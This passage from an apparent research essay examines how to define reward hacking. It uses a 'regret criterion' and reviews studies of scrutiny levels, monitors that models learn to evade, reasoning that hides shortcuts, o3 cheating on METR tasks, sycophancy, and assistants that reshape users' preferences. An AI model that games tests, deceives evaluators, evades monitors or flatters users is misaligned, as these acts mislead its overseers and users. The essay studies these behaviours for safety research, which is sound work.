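Suppose a program is supposed to return the median of a list. It returns a wrong answer inside an object that counts as equal to everything, so it passes every test. Or suppose a writer shows a chatbot a short story with excellent dialogue and a weak ending. The chatbot's review spends nine sentences on the dialogue and one on the ending, all of them true. The writer rates the review 9, but would have given a 7 to an equally accurate review with the proportions reversed.

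| Definition | What it classifies | The program | The review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | the reward in a state | corrupt | depends on the true reward |
| Skalse and colleagues | a pair of reward functions | hackable | depends on the true reward |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | a trained policy | depends on the base policy | depends on the true reward and the base policy |
| Hu and colleagues | a submission | hack | no hack |
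| Gomez, policy | an approach to a task | hack | unclear |
| Gomez, counting rule | a run | no hack, if read literally | no hack |
| Biddulph and Carroll | a response in one environment | not covered | no hack |
| Regret criterion | a reward | hack | depends on the writer |

The program is an easy case, and most exceptions come from what each definition classifies. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition counts a model as reward hacking if it solved 30% of problems before training and now fakes all of them, but not if it solved 2% before and now solves 10% and fakes the other 90%. Gomez's policy prohibits this exact trick, but the counting rule covers only hardcoded answers and edited test files, and the program does neither. The model that inspected the code for Gomez might have flagged it anyway. Biddulph and Carroll would have to write a definition for the new environment, although the program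 clearly fits their general idea of raising the proxy and lowering the true reward.

If the object contained the *correct* median, the program would pass Hu and colleagues' strict test and would not be a hack. It probably would not be a hack under the regret criterion either, since someone who read the code might wonder what the object was for but would still have the program they wanted.

Hu and colleagues can also classify the wrong answer as a hack only because someone had noticed always-equal objects before. The first time a system used one, $D(s)$ would have been empty, and the answer would not have counted as a hack under their definition. A person reading the code would have withdrawn the reward without needing a list. A list of exploits is in effect a record of past withdrawals, so it is quick to apply but always somewhat out of date.

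The review is harder to classify because nobody has said what it was for. If the true reward measures accuracy, the two reviews are equally good and the flattering one exploits nothing. If it measures how much the review helps the writer revise, the flattering one might be worth 4 and the plainer one 8, which reverses the writer's ranking and makes the pair of rewards hackable. In that case, the chatbot is reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense if its reviews used to be worth 6, but not if they used to be worth 3.

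Most of the working definitions do not count the review as reward hacking, because it contains no exploit and does not agree with anything false. It is unclear whether Gomez's policy would, because an accurate review can still score badly in "a different evaluation environment", such as one where an editor does the scoring. Biddulph and Carroll's broad definition could count the *plan* behind the review as reward hacking, though not the review itself, if the chatbot's instructions told it to agree with writers who think their work is good.

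Under the regret criterion, the natural test is to show the writer both reviews. One writer might realize that the flattering review had led her to think of the ending as a detail, and lower that review's score from 9 to 5. Another might have known about the ending all along and wanted encouragement before fixing it, so she would keep the score at 9. It seems right that identical reviews can deserve different rewards from people who wanted different things. But a developer training one chatbot for both writers can't simply adopt both scores. The developer could train the chatbot to ask what each writer wants, or could decide what reviews are for in general, which amounts to writing down a true reward.

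## How much scrutiny changes evaluators' verdicts

The writer who lowered her score for a flattering review had read only one other, plainer review. With a week to think and an editor's advice, she might lower the score again, or start to find fault with the plainer review too. People who otherwise agree on the regret criterion can still disagree about how hard the evaluator should look the second time. An evaluator who looks only quickly will miss hacks, but one who looks very thoroughly will catch more of them and also take points from work with ordinary imperfections, and sometimes for faults that aren't there.

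Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rewarded answers are hacks. A quick review that catches 20% of the hacks and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers withdraws reward from 10 hacks and about 10 honest answers. A thorough review that catches 90% of the hacks and wrongly flags 10% of the honest answers withdraws reward from 45 hacks and 95 honest answers. The thorough review misses 5 hacks instead of 40, but more than two thirds of the answers that lose reward are honest.

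The choice of level of scrutiny would matter less if evaluators stopped changing their verdicts after some point, however much longer they looked. Several experiments provide evidence on this by varying the evaluators' time, help or skill. Those from 2022 to 2024 used models much weaker than today's, so they are better evidence about human evaluators than about current systems.

### Under a time limit

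Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what people miss under time pressure. In a reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide whether a model had picked the right one of two answers. They could consult the passage, about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and the model's argument for its answer. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

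The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model built for the task and another with a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. In the table, the number before each arrow was measured before RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts (%) | Wrong outputs approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
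| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes in both reading conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Those programs were harder to read and better at passing the simple tests that people tend to write. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

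The study does not report separately how often evaluators wrongly faulted good work. Its overall error rate includes those cases, but it also counts "not sure" as disapproval, so some of the errors are right answers that an evaluator was only unsure about. For the reading questions, the correct answers came from three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. The experiment therefore compares hurried verdicts with unhurried ones, which is close to the comparison the regret criterion requires, although different people gave the two verdicts.

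Researchers dispute how much of the change was due to RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of it to bugs that made the training unrealistic. The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, so the model usually couldn't have found the right answer, and the reward model never received the story. When they fixed these bugs in one of the three settings, accuracy rose along with the reward, but they didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team replied that truncation is common and that withholding the story simulated raters with no time to check it.

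This dispute doesn't affect the figures from before RLHF, when people given three or ten minutes approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs. The figures from after RLHF show that training can make wrong outputs much more convincing, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so.

### More help finds more faults

Evaluators can examine work more closely without spending much more time. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to list everything wrong with short summaries and set no time limit. Some labellers also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Unassisted labellers found fault with 54% of model-written summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Assisted labellers took only slightly longer, but found fault with 78% and gave an average rating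 of 4.9.

Most of the extra faults were minor, and many were omissions. The labellers had become stricter, so the extra faults don't show that another quarter of the summaries had been reward hacking.

The researchers also tested whether assisted labellers were accepting bad criticism. They had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, then checked how often labellers found it. Assistance raised the share of flaws found from 27% to 45%, so labellers with help and all the time they wanted still missed more than half. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones. But assisted labellers made many more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

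*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) studied a more demanding task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. They spent around 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. Even so, they caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. These assisted contractors reported fewer invented or trivial bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than unassisted contractors.

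The method even has a dial for the amount of scrutiny. For each program, it generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{quality score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}.$$

A higher $\lambda$ produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more spurious ones. McAleese and colleagues could measure the trade-off but didn't know which setting would be best for producing training data.

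Of these early studies, the same paper comes closest to an actual withdrawal of reward. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to another person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group. But the 6% shows how often a verdict changes when only the rater changes, so if an audit withdraws reward from 6% of answers, the cause may be nothing more than disagreement between raters.

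### Arguments on both sides

Unlike a critique, which only argues against an answer, a debate has two models defend different answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with 21 human judges, who answered questions about stories they couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories, and a tool checked whether their quotations were genuine. Each transcript was at most 900 words, and judges had four weeks to complete 47 questions.

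People chose the wrong answer 40% of the time with no help, 22% after hearing from a single model that argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, and 12% after a debate. There were only two answers, so anyone who accepted the wrong one also rejected the right one. These error rates therefore combine missed faults with faults wrongly found in the right answer.

In this experiment, verdicts did settle. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and a weak one got worse with more. Human judges were right 88% of the time, close to the 89% or more that Khan and colleagues would expect from people who could read the story. If judges set aside every verdict they were less than 75% confident in, they kept 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right. An evaluator could likewise withdraw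 a reward only when confident in the second judgment.

Such results depend on having an opponent. When the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters, judges became more accurate, but when they selected for a more persuasive single adviser, judges became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge with a single adviser. Much ordinary rating of chatbots therefore uses the less reliable arrangement. The paper also cites an experiment in which human advisers caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

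In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with language models and tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, and giving the judge the article worked even better than debate.

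In one variation, a model chose which answer to defend, as a real system would. Debate made judges slightly worse at accepting the model's right answers and much better at rejecting its wrong ones. The effect on overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. If debate lowered accuracy by 3 points on right answers and raised it by 20 on wrong ones, it would raise overall accuracy once the model was wrong more than about 13% of the time.

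### Help that stops helping

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a task that raters already do, checking facts in chatbot replies. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini that skilled raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. In the first round, 475 people recruited online checked sentences with their own web searches, spending about two and a half minutes on each on average. They were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. A fact-checking model was right 87.7% of the time.

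The model was much less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it scored 60.5% and the human majority scored 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest gave an overall score of 89.3%. When people could also see the model's search results and selected quotations, the overall score rose to 91.3%.

More information didn't always make raters more accurate. Seeing the quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the uncertain sentences that the model had judged correctly, and did not lower it on those the model had judged wrongly. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the model was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people with no help. A developer who shows evaluators an AI's verdict before asking whether they would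 withdraw a reward is therefore partly measuring how much the evaluators trust the AI.

In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than those with no help. Practice may not fully explain the improvement, because raters in the later experiments also averaged about half as many sentences an hour. Whatever the cause, help that improves a group's verdicts can worsen them a few rounds later.

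Jain and colleagues report overall accuracy but not how often raters faulted accurate sentences. They also score "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", so a cautious rater who couldn't find a source for a true sentence would count as having wrongly faulted it.

These studies don't support a single curve along which verdicts improve with scrutiny and then level off. One fact can change a verdict, as it did for the shoppers in the hindsight study, while another round of debate may change nothing. Verdicts seem most likely to settle when the question has a definite answer and the evaluator can check the evidence for it. When evaluators have to find every fault in a piece of writing, they keep finding more as they get more help.

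### Taking reward back automatically

Nobody can spend 50 minutes reviewing each of the millions of outputs in a training run. Developers can instead use a monitor to look for hacks and withdraw the reward for any it finds. Training then rewards the system for producing work that gets past the monitor.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using the small model Qwen3-4B on three tasks. In a programming task, the model could redefine the function that ran its tests. In a medical task, it earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. In a task that involved writing short biographies, it could earn more by adding false details. They ran each experiment ten times.

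A program earned 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling. The standard penalty for a flagged program was 3 points, so a detected hack kept only the half point, which is close to a literal withdrawal of the undeserved reward. The monitor was either a probe of the model's internal activity or a language-model judge that read the code. With either one, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models were much worse at programming than a model trained without the loophole.

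Some arithmetic shows how accurate a monitor has to be. Let $p$ be the probability that it classifies an attempt correctly, whatever the model writes, and let $q$ be the probability that an honest attempt solves the problem. The expected rewards are

$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 3p, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3q - 3(1-p).$$

The last term is the cost of false accusations. Honest work pays better when

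$$p > 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

Wong and colleagues calculate that a hack is worth 0.8 and an honest attempt 1.25 when the monitor is 90% accurate and the chance of solving the problem is 35%. At that success rate, the monitor has to be more than 82.5% accurate for an honest attempt to be worth more than a hack. If honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, it has to be more than 90% accurate.

But the formula assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random. The researchers simulated such monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Real monitors make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, so a model can learn to exploit them, which it can't do with random errors. Hacks in runs with the judge were more likely to include an explanation after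 the code (29%, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs) or a printout of labelled test results. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's errors, so they explain only part of its failure.

A judge's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training. Four judges had about the same accuracy beforehand, but the more capable ones lost less of it during training. Bringing in a new judge afterwards was not enough either. In three runs, accuracy dropped by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the model had never encountered. A second judge's verdict is less independent than it looks if the same explanation can mislead both judges. Unlike these judges, the monitor in Li and colleagues' game kept learning as the agent did.

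Wong and colleagues also compared ways of using a monitor's verdict. *Screening* drops a flagged attempt from training without rewarding or penalizing it. Screening with the probe stopped the model from shifting its internal activity to avoid detection, but the model could still learn hacks that the probe did not recognize. Screening with the judge brought no benefit. Weak or infrequent penalties failed to stop hacking, while strong ones suppressed more of it but led the model to evade the monitor more. When the penalty was twice the reward for passing and grew with the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing wrong answers that evaded the monitor.

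In earlier runs on the same programming task, hacking rose to 0.9% even when screening used a perfect monitor, while penalties kept it at about zero. Screening removed the successful hacks but not the correct programs that also tampered with the tests, so tampering persisted.

The researchers then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks by using easier problems, setting monitors to flag more attempts, switching to a more capable judge, and screening with the probe. In the medical task, the improved judge cut the hacking rate by about 23 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without reducing performance. In the biography task, the improved judge cut the rate by 86 points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9.

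One of their recommendations is to accept a high rate of false alarms to catch more hacks. That can make sense in training, where a false alarm lowers the reward for an honest attempt but the average effect may still be good. It doesn't help decide whether a particular answer was a hack, because every false alarm is then a wrong verdict.

### Reasoning that stops mentioning shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is often the best evidence that a model took a shortcut. But Baker and colleagues found that if training penalizes a model when a monitor detects reward hacking in its reasoning, the model may keep hacking and obscure its reasoning.

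Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. An evaluator who relies on that reasoning to decide when to withdraw reward misses the other 10. If penalizing the shortcuts leaves the model taking just as many but mentioning only 60, the same evaluator, reading just as carefully, misses 40. Withdrawals fall by a third, which could look like an improvement in the model's behaviour. Specifying the evaluator's time and tools therefore doesn't fully specify the level of scrutiny, because training can change how much the reasoning reveals.

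Developers could try to protect this evidence by never penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, but that may not be enough. Wong and colleagues cite later research in which training against a monitor that received only final outputs also made the reasoning less revealing. An evaluator needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the system's account of itself, such as the files it changed or its results on tests it has never encountered.

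### Where to set the level

The most lenient rule assumes that evaluators check only what they ordinarily would. It protects honest work from complaints about flaws that nobody usually looks for, and it lets people know the standard in advance. However, the ordinary check is usually what produced the reward, so repeating it will tend to confirm the original verdict. In the reading task, evaluators following this rule would have accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers before RLHF and at least 65% afterwards. A system could make its rewards legitimate just by getting better at fooling evaluators who check as usual. The rule works for lapses, as when a rater who normally reads the source skips it once, but not for systematic exploitation.

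Another option is to assume the evaluator knows whatever they could have checked within their budget. A developer can actually run this test by giving a random sample of outputs the most careful review the budget allows. The critique and fact-checking studies suggest that the rule should specify what kind of help reviewers get as well as how many hours they spend, and that reviewers should see the evidence before any AI verdict. To control for chance, the developer can have other people repeat the original quick check on the same sample and count how many verdicts change without the more careful review.

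Under this rule, a company that budgets three minutes per answer will appear to have fewer hacks than one that budgets fifty. The verdict on an old reward can also change as AI critics become cheaper. Both problems are tolerable in an audit that reports its budget, but they are a reason not to make affordability part of the definition of reward hacking.

Informed oversight sets the level of scrutiny by what the system knew. If a summarizer knows it has left out the main result, the omission counts against it even when a hurried rater misses it. An honest mistake isn't condemned just because an expert could have found it, so this rule is the least likely to punish ordinary imperfections. Its weakness is that it needs evidence of what the system knew, and training can make that evidence less reliable. Baker and colleagues found that written reasoning can become less informative under training,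 and Wong and colleagues' model learned to shift the internal activity that a probe was reading. A developer who wants to use this rule should keep at least one source of evidence out of the reward. When a model's knowledge can't be read, it also helps to compare its errors before and after training, as with the misread tables.

The remaining possibility is to set no limit on scrutiny. No experiment can apply this rule directly, so researchers substitute a known answer, such as the verdict of untimed readers, a full set of tests or a planted flaw. These substitutes are reasonable for questions with definite answers. But the results of Saunders and colleagues suggest that an evaluator given ever more help would find something to criticize in nearly every summary or essay. If losing any points made a reward illegitimate, hardly any reward would be legitimate.

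Comparing two outputs avoids much of this problem if both get the same scrutiny. If closer reading had also lowered the honest drug-trial summary's score by a point, the misleading summary would still have lost its lead. Both outputs tend to have ordinary imperfections, so finding them is more likely to lower both scores than to reverse the ranking.

A developer can therefore raise the level of scrutiny in steps, say from three minutes to an hour, then to an hour with critiques, then to a debate, and record which output evaluators rate higher at each step. If the order reverses once and then stays the same, the exact level matters little beyond that point, although a trick that defeats every available method would still go unnoticed. If the order keeps changing, the verdict depends on where the developer stops, so the developer should report that level with the verdict.

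## Cases in which the test gives no clear verdict

Some cases stay unclear however closely the evaluator looks. A fully informed evaluator may have no reward to withdraw, or several evaluators may reach conflicting judgments. Luck in the outcome and the order in which someone learns the facts can also leave the verdict open, though many hard cases involve neither.

### Cheating that could not have worked

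In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, describes models that cheated on tests of programming and AI research. Most of its examples come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. One task was to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the running test for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the synchronization that the scorer needed to time it. Anyone who understood the code would withdraw the reward.

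METR looked for such cases in two ways. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating tends to produce implausibly high scores, so the researchers read the runs with the strangest scores. When they found cheating, they read every run in that group of tasks and found many failed attempts to cheat. Looking for strange scores doesn't work on HCAST, a larger set of tasks whose scores can't exceed 1, so they had another model read the transcripts and flag anything suspicious. Both methods produced many false alarms, so people checked every flagged run.

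o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which works out at about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. A likely reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks may also be harder. The true rates could well be higher. When METR tried both methods on the same runs by an older model, they agreed on two cases, but the monitor found two that the search through high scores had missed, and the search found one that the monitor had missed.

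The counts also depend on whether they include failed attempts. In one task, agents often assumed they had access to the answers to a set of programming-contest problems and wrote code to read them, but no such answers existed. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because training that rewarded hacks might have instilled the behaviour, but conceded that it is unclear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is "cheating".

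On a strict reading of the regret criterion, an attempt that earned nothing is not reward hacking, because the evaluator has no reward to withdraw. Yet the same code might have earned full marks if someone had left the answers in the right folder, and it would be odd if that determined whether the agent's conduct counted as hacking. A defender of the criterion could apply it to the reward the behaviour *would* have earned if the agent had been right about its situation. An informed evaluator would presumably withdraw that reward.

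This repair requires some idea of what the agent believed. If it thought the answers were worked examples it was free to use, reading them would have been innocent in the situation it imagined. Instead of guessing, developers could put real answers in a copy of the task, tell the agent they are off limits, and see whether it reads them.

METR left another task out of its results. The task's instructions allowed only a small set of operations from the PyTorch programming library. Models often used forbidden operations, and often got very high scores by doing so because the scorer often failed to detect them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break the rule or had just forgotten it.

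Here an evaluator who noticed the forbidden operations would withdraw the reward, but it is unclear whether the model was hacking or had forgotten the rule. A forgetful model should break the rule about as often when it gains nothing by doing so, and reminding it of the rule halfway through should help, whereas a learned strategy should appear mostly where it increases the reward. On a different task, METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, which is hard to explain by forgetfulness. Even when the prompt presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

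After o3 produced one of its plans for cheating, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. This is good evidence that o3 already had the information an evaluator would need to withdraw the reward. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks did fit the user's intention, which is harder to interpret. METR suggests that a model may treat some tests as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task is to hack something.

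A sincere "yes" might show that the instructions were ambiguous, but it wouldn't make the reward legitimate, since a system can exploit a fault without knowing it. If human experts also disagree about what the instructions allow, the developer should clarify the task before calling anything a hack. METR had people attempt its tasks, with money at stake, and knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did, so most of its instructions were probably clear enough.

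### People who like the flattery anyway

Flattery counts as reward hacking under the regret criterion only if people would mark it down once they knew about it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many people wouldn't, or would mark it down only slightly.

People like flattery when nobody has warned them about it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the flattering model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots. One took their side, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that took their side. They tended to say that it understood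 them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel. The chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label, while others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, that it might also agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

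The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about a quarter of a point at most. People felt just as understood as before, were no more willing to apologize, and were no less convinced that they had been in the right.

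This result is not enough to show that nearly all of the reward survives disclosure and is therefore legitimate. The banner warned only that the chatbot *may* take the user's side, which is much weaker than learning that it had instructions to do so whatever the user had done. The researchers told participants about the instructions only after collecting the ratings. Asking for the ratings again at that point would have been almost exactly the test that the regret criterion calls for. Because every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, the experiment also can't show whether people who had read the warning would still have preferred that chatbot to a franker one.

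Other results suggest that flattery loses its appeal when it becomes obvious. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that agreeing with the user made an already friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 59 points for a version instructed to be more sycophantic. People rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and their demand to use it again was slightly lower.

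Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the ordinary chatbot's advice brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. They think users expect some flattery and discount it. If so, rewards may survive disclosure simply because the warning tells people nothing new. This explanation is less convincing for personal quarrels, because earlier experiments found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict, and the warnings did nothing to restore that willingness.

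Agreement is not always flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. An evaluator is right to keep the reward in those cases.

The most direct test so far has no results beyond a pilot. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a plan to have 800 people answer multiple-choice questions and rate AI answers that agree or disagree with theirs. Half will learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. The researchers treat ratings from people who know the truth as their actual preferences, and ratings from people who don't as a model of how annotators work in practice. In the pilot, people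 who knew the truth rated wrong answers differently depending on whether the AI had agreed with them, by at least 0.62 standard deviations. The registration doesn't include the direction of this difference. If they preferred the answers that agreed with them, people can favor flattering answers even after learning that those answers are wrong.

Defenders of the criterion can reply that a single rating combines too many things. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel may want comfort, advice or both. Learning that the chatbot would have taken anyone's side gives them a reason to think less of its advice, but less clearly a reason to regret the comfort. If the two were rated separately, an evaluator could withdraw the rating for advice and keep the one for comfort.

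If someone knows exactly what the chatbot did, wants advice about a quarrel, and still gives it full marks, the regret criterion counts the reward as legitimate. Its defenders should probably accept this consequence. A developer may still have good reasons to train the chatbot differently. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The other party to the quarrel may also never get an apology, and doesn't get to rate the conversation. But these are objections to what the user wants, and presenting them as the user's own regret would be misleading.

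### When evaluators disagree

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 pleased users in small trials but left some expert testers uneasy. OpenAI says the testers worried more about the model's tone and style than about flattery, which the company's formal tests didn't track. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that other users complained after the release that the model was obsequious.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as adding that its changes, including the new signal based on users' clicks, had weakened the main reward signal "which had been holding sycophancy in check". So OpenAI already had a reward that discouraged flattery, and users' approval partly overrode it.

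Whether the flattering answers were reward hacks depends on whose second judgment counts. Adding up the users' judgments doesn't help much, because the result depends on how we add them. Suppose that everyone rates a plain answer 7 and a flattering one 8. After learning more about the flattering answer, 70% of users keep their rating and 30% lower it to 4. In a vote, the flattering answer still wins by 70 to 30. Its average rating, however, is

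$$0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 4 = 6.8,$$

which is now below 7. The same changes of mind reverse the ranking under one rule and leave it alone under the other.

One solution is to name the evaluator in advance. The developer is a reasonable choice, because it decides how much users' clicks count towards the reward. But then a developer could call anything it dislikes a hack. For example, if a phone company's chatbot truthfully tells customers that a cheaper plan would suit them, the company might want to withdraw the reward and call the answer a hack, even though the customers are delighted with it.

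The developer would therefore also have to state what the reward is for, and base any withdrawal on that purpose. OpenAI's complaint that the answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous" meets this condition if the purpose was to help users. The phone company's complaint doesn't, unless the company admits that the chatbot's job was to sell expensive plans. Users' ratings would then be evidence of whether the chatbot had served the stated purpose, and a developer could give more weight to ratings from people who had seen more of its behaviour.

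Sometimes no individual rating is wrong, but the total is still misleading. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, the model answers a startup's customers and is told to share a rating link at the end of each conversation. Some customers are friendly and satisfied, and others are belligerent. The researchers measure how much more often the model leaves out the link for the belligerent ones.

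Suppose that 50 friendly customers would each give a 5 and 50 angry ones would each give a 2. If everyone gets the link, the average is 3.5. If the model sends it to all the friendly customers but only ten of the angry ones, the average is

$$\frac{50 \times 5 + 10 \times 2}{60} = 4.5.$$

Every customer would stand by their rating after seeing the full record, so a test of individual ratings finds nothing to withdraw. But the manager who reads the average has been misled. If the manager's judgment of the whole set counts, the verdict is clear, because a manager who knew about the missing links would take a point off the score.

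A model might also leave out the rating link because asking an angry customer for a rating seems tactless. The manager should correct the average whatever the motive, but calling the omission hacking requires some reason to think that the high score encouraged it. One way to find out would be to tell the model that ratings don't affect how anyone evaluates it, and see whether angry customers start getting the link.

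Some more general evidence suggests that training encourages this behavior. All the frontier models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited most of the eight settings at least some of the time. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks exploited the settings 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was much larger in the coding settings (301%) than in the others (43%), so training on code may be only part of the explanation for a model that picks its customers.

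### When the system changes the evaluator

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

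The paper models this with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, $\theta$. If a trajectory consists of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, its value according to one state of mind is

$$U_\theta = \sum_{t} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

In another of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob values each showing at −100, and the converted Bob values it at +100. Suppose the system shows him the theories five times.

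| Who judges | Total value |
|---|---|
| The original Bob, for all five steps | −500 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 400 = +300 |
| The converted Bob, for all five steps | +500 |

The regret criterion relies on a second judgment, made after the first. Unless we specify otherwise, Bob makes it after the system has changed his views, and he has no regrets. The more thoroughly a system changes its evaluator, the less likely the evaluator is to withdraw the reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF has the same weakness. People compare answers after reading them, so a model can do well by persuading them to favour the answer it has given.

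Letting the earlier self decide avoids this problem but creates others. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted at the start, when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, would encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them on his own. The paper also adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into years of misery.

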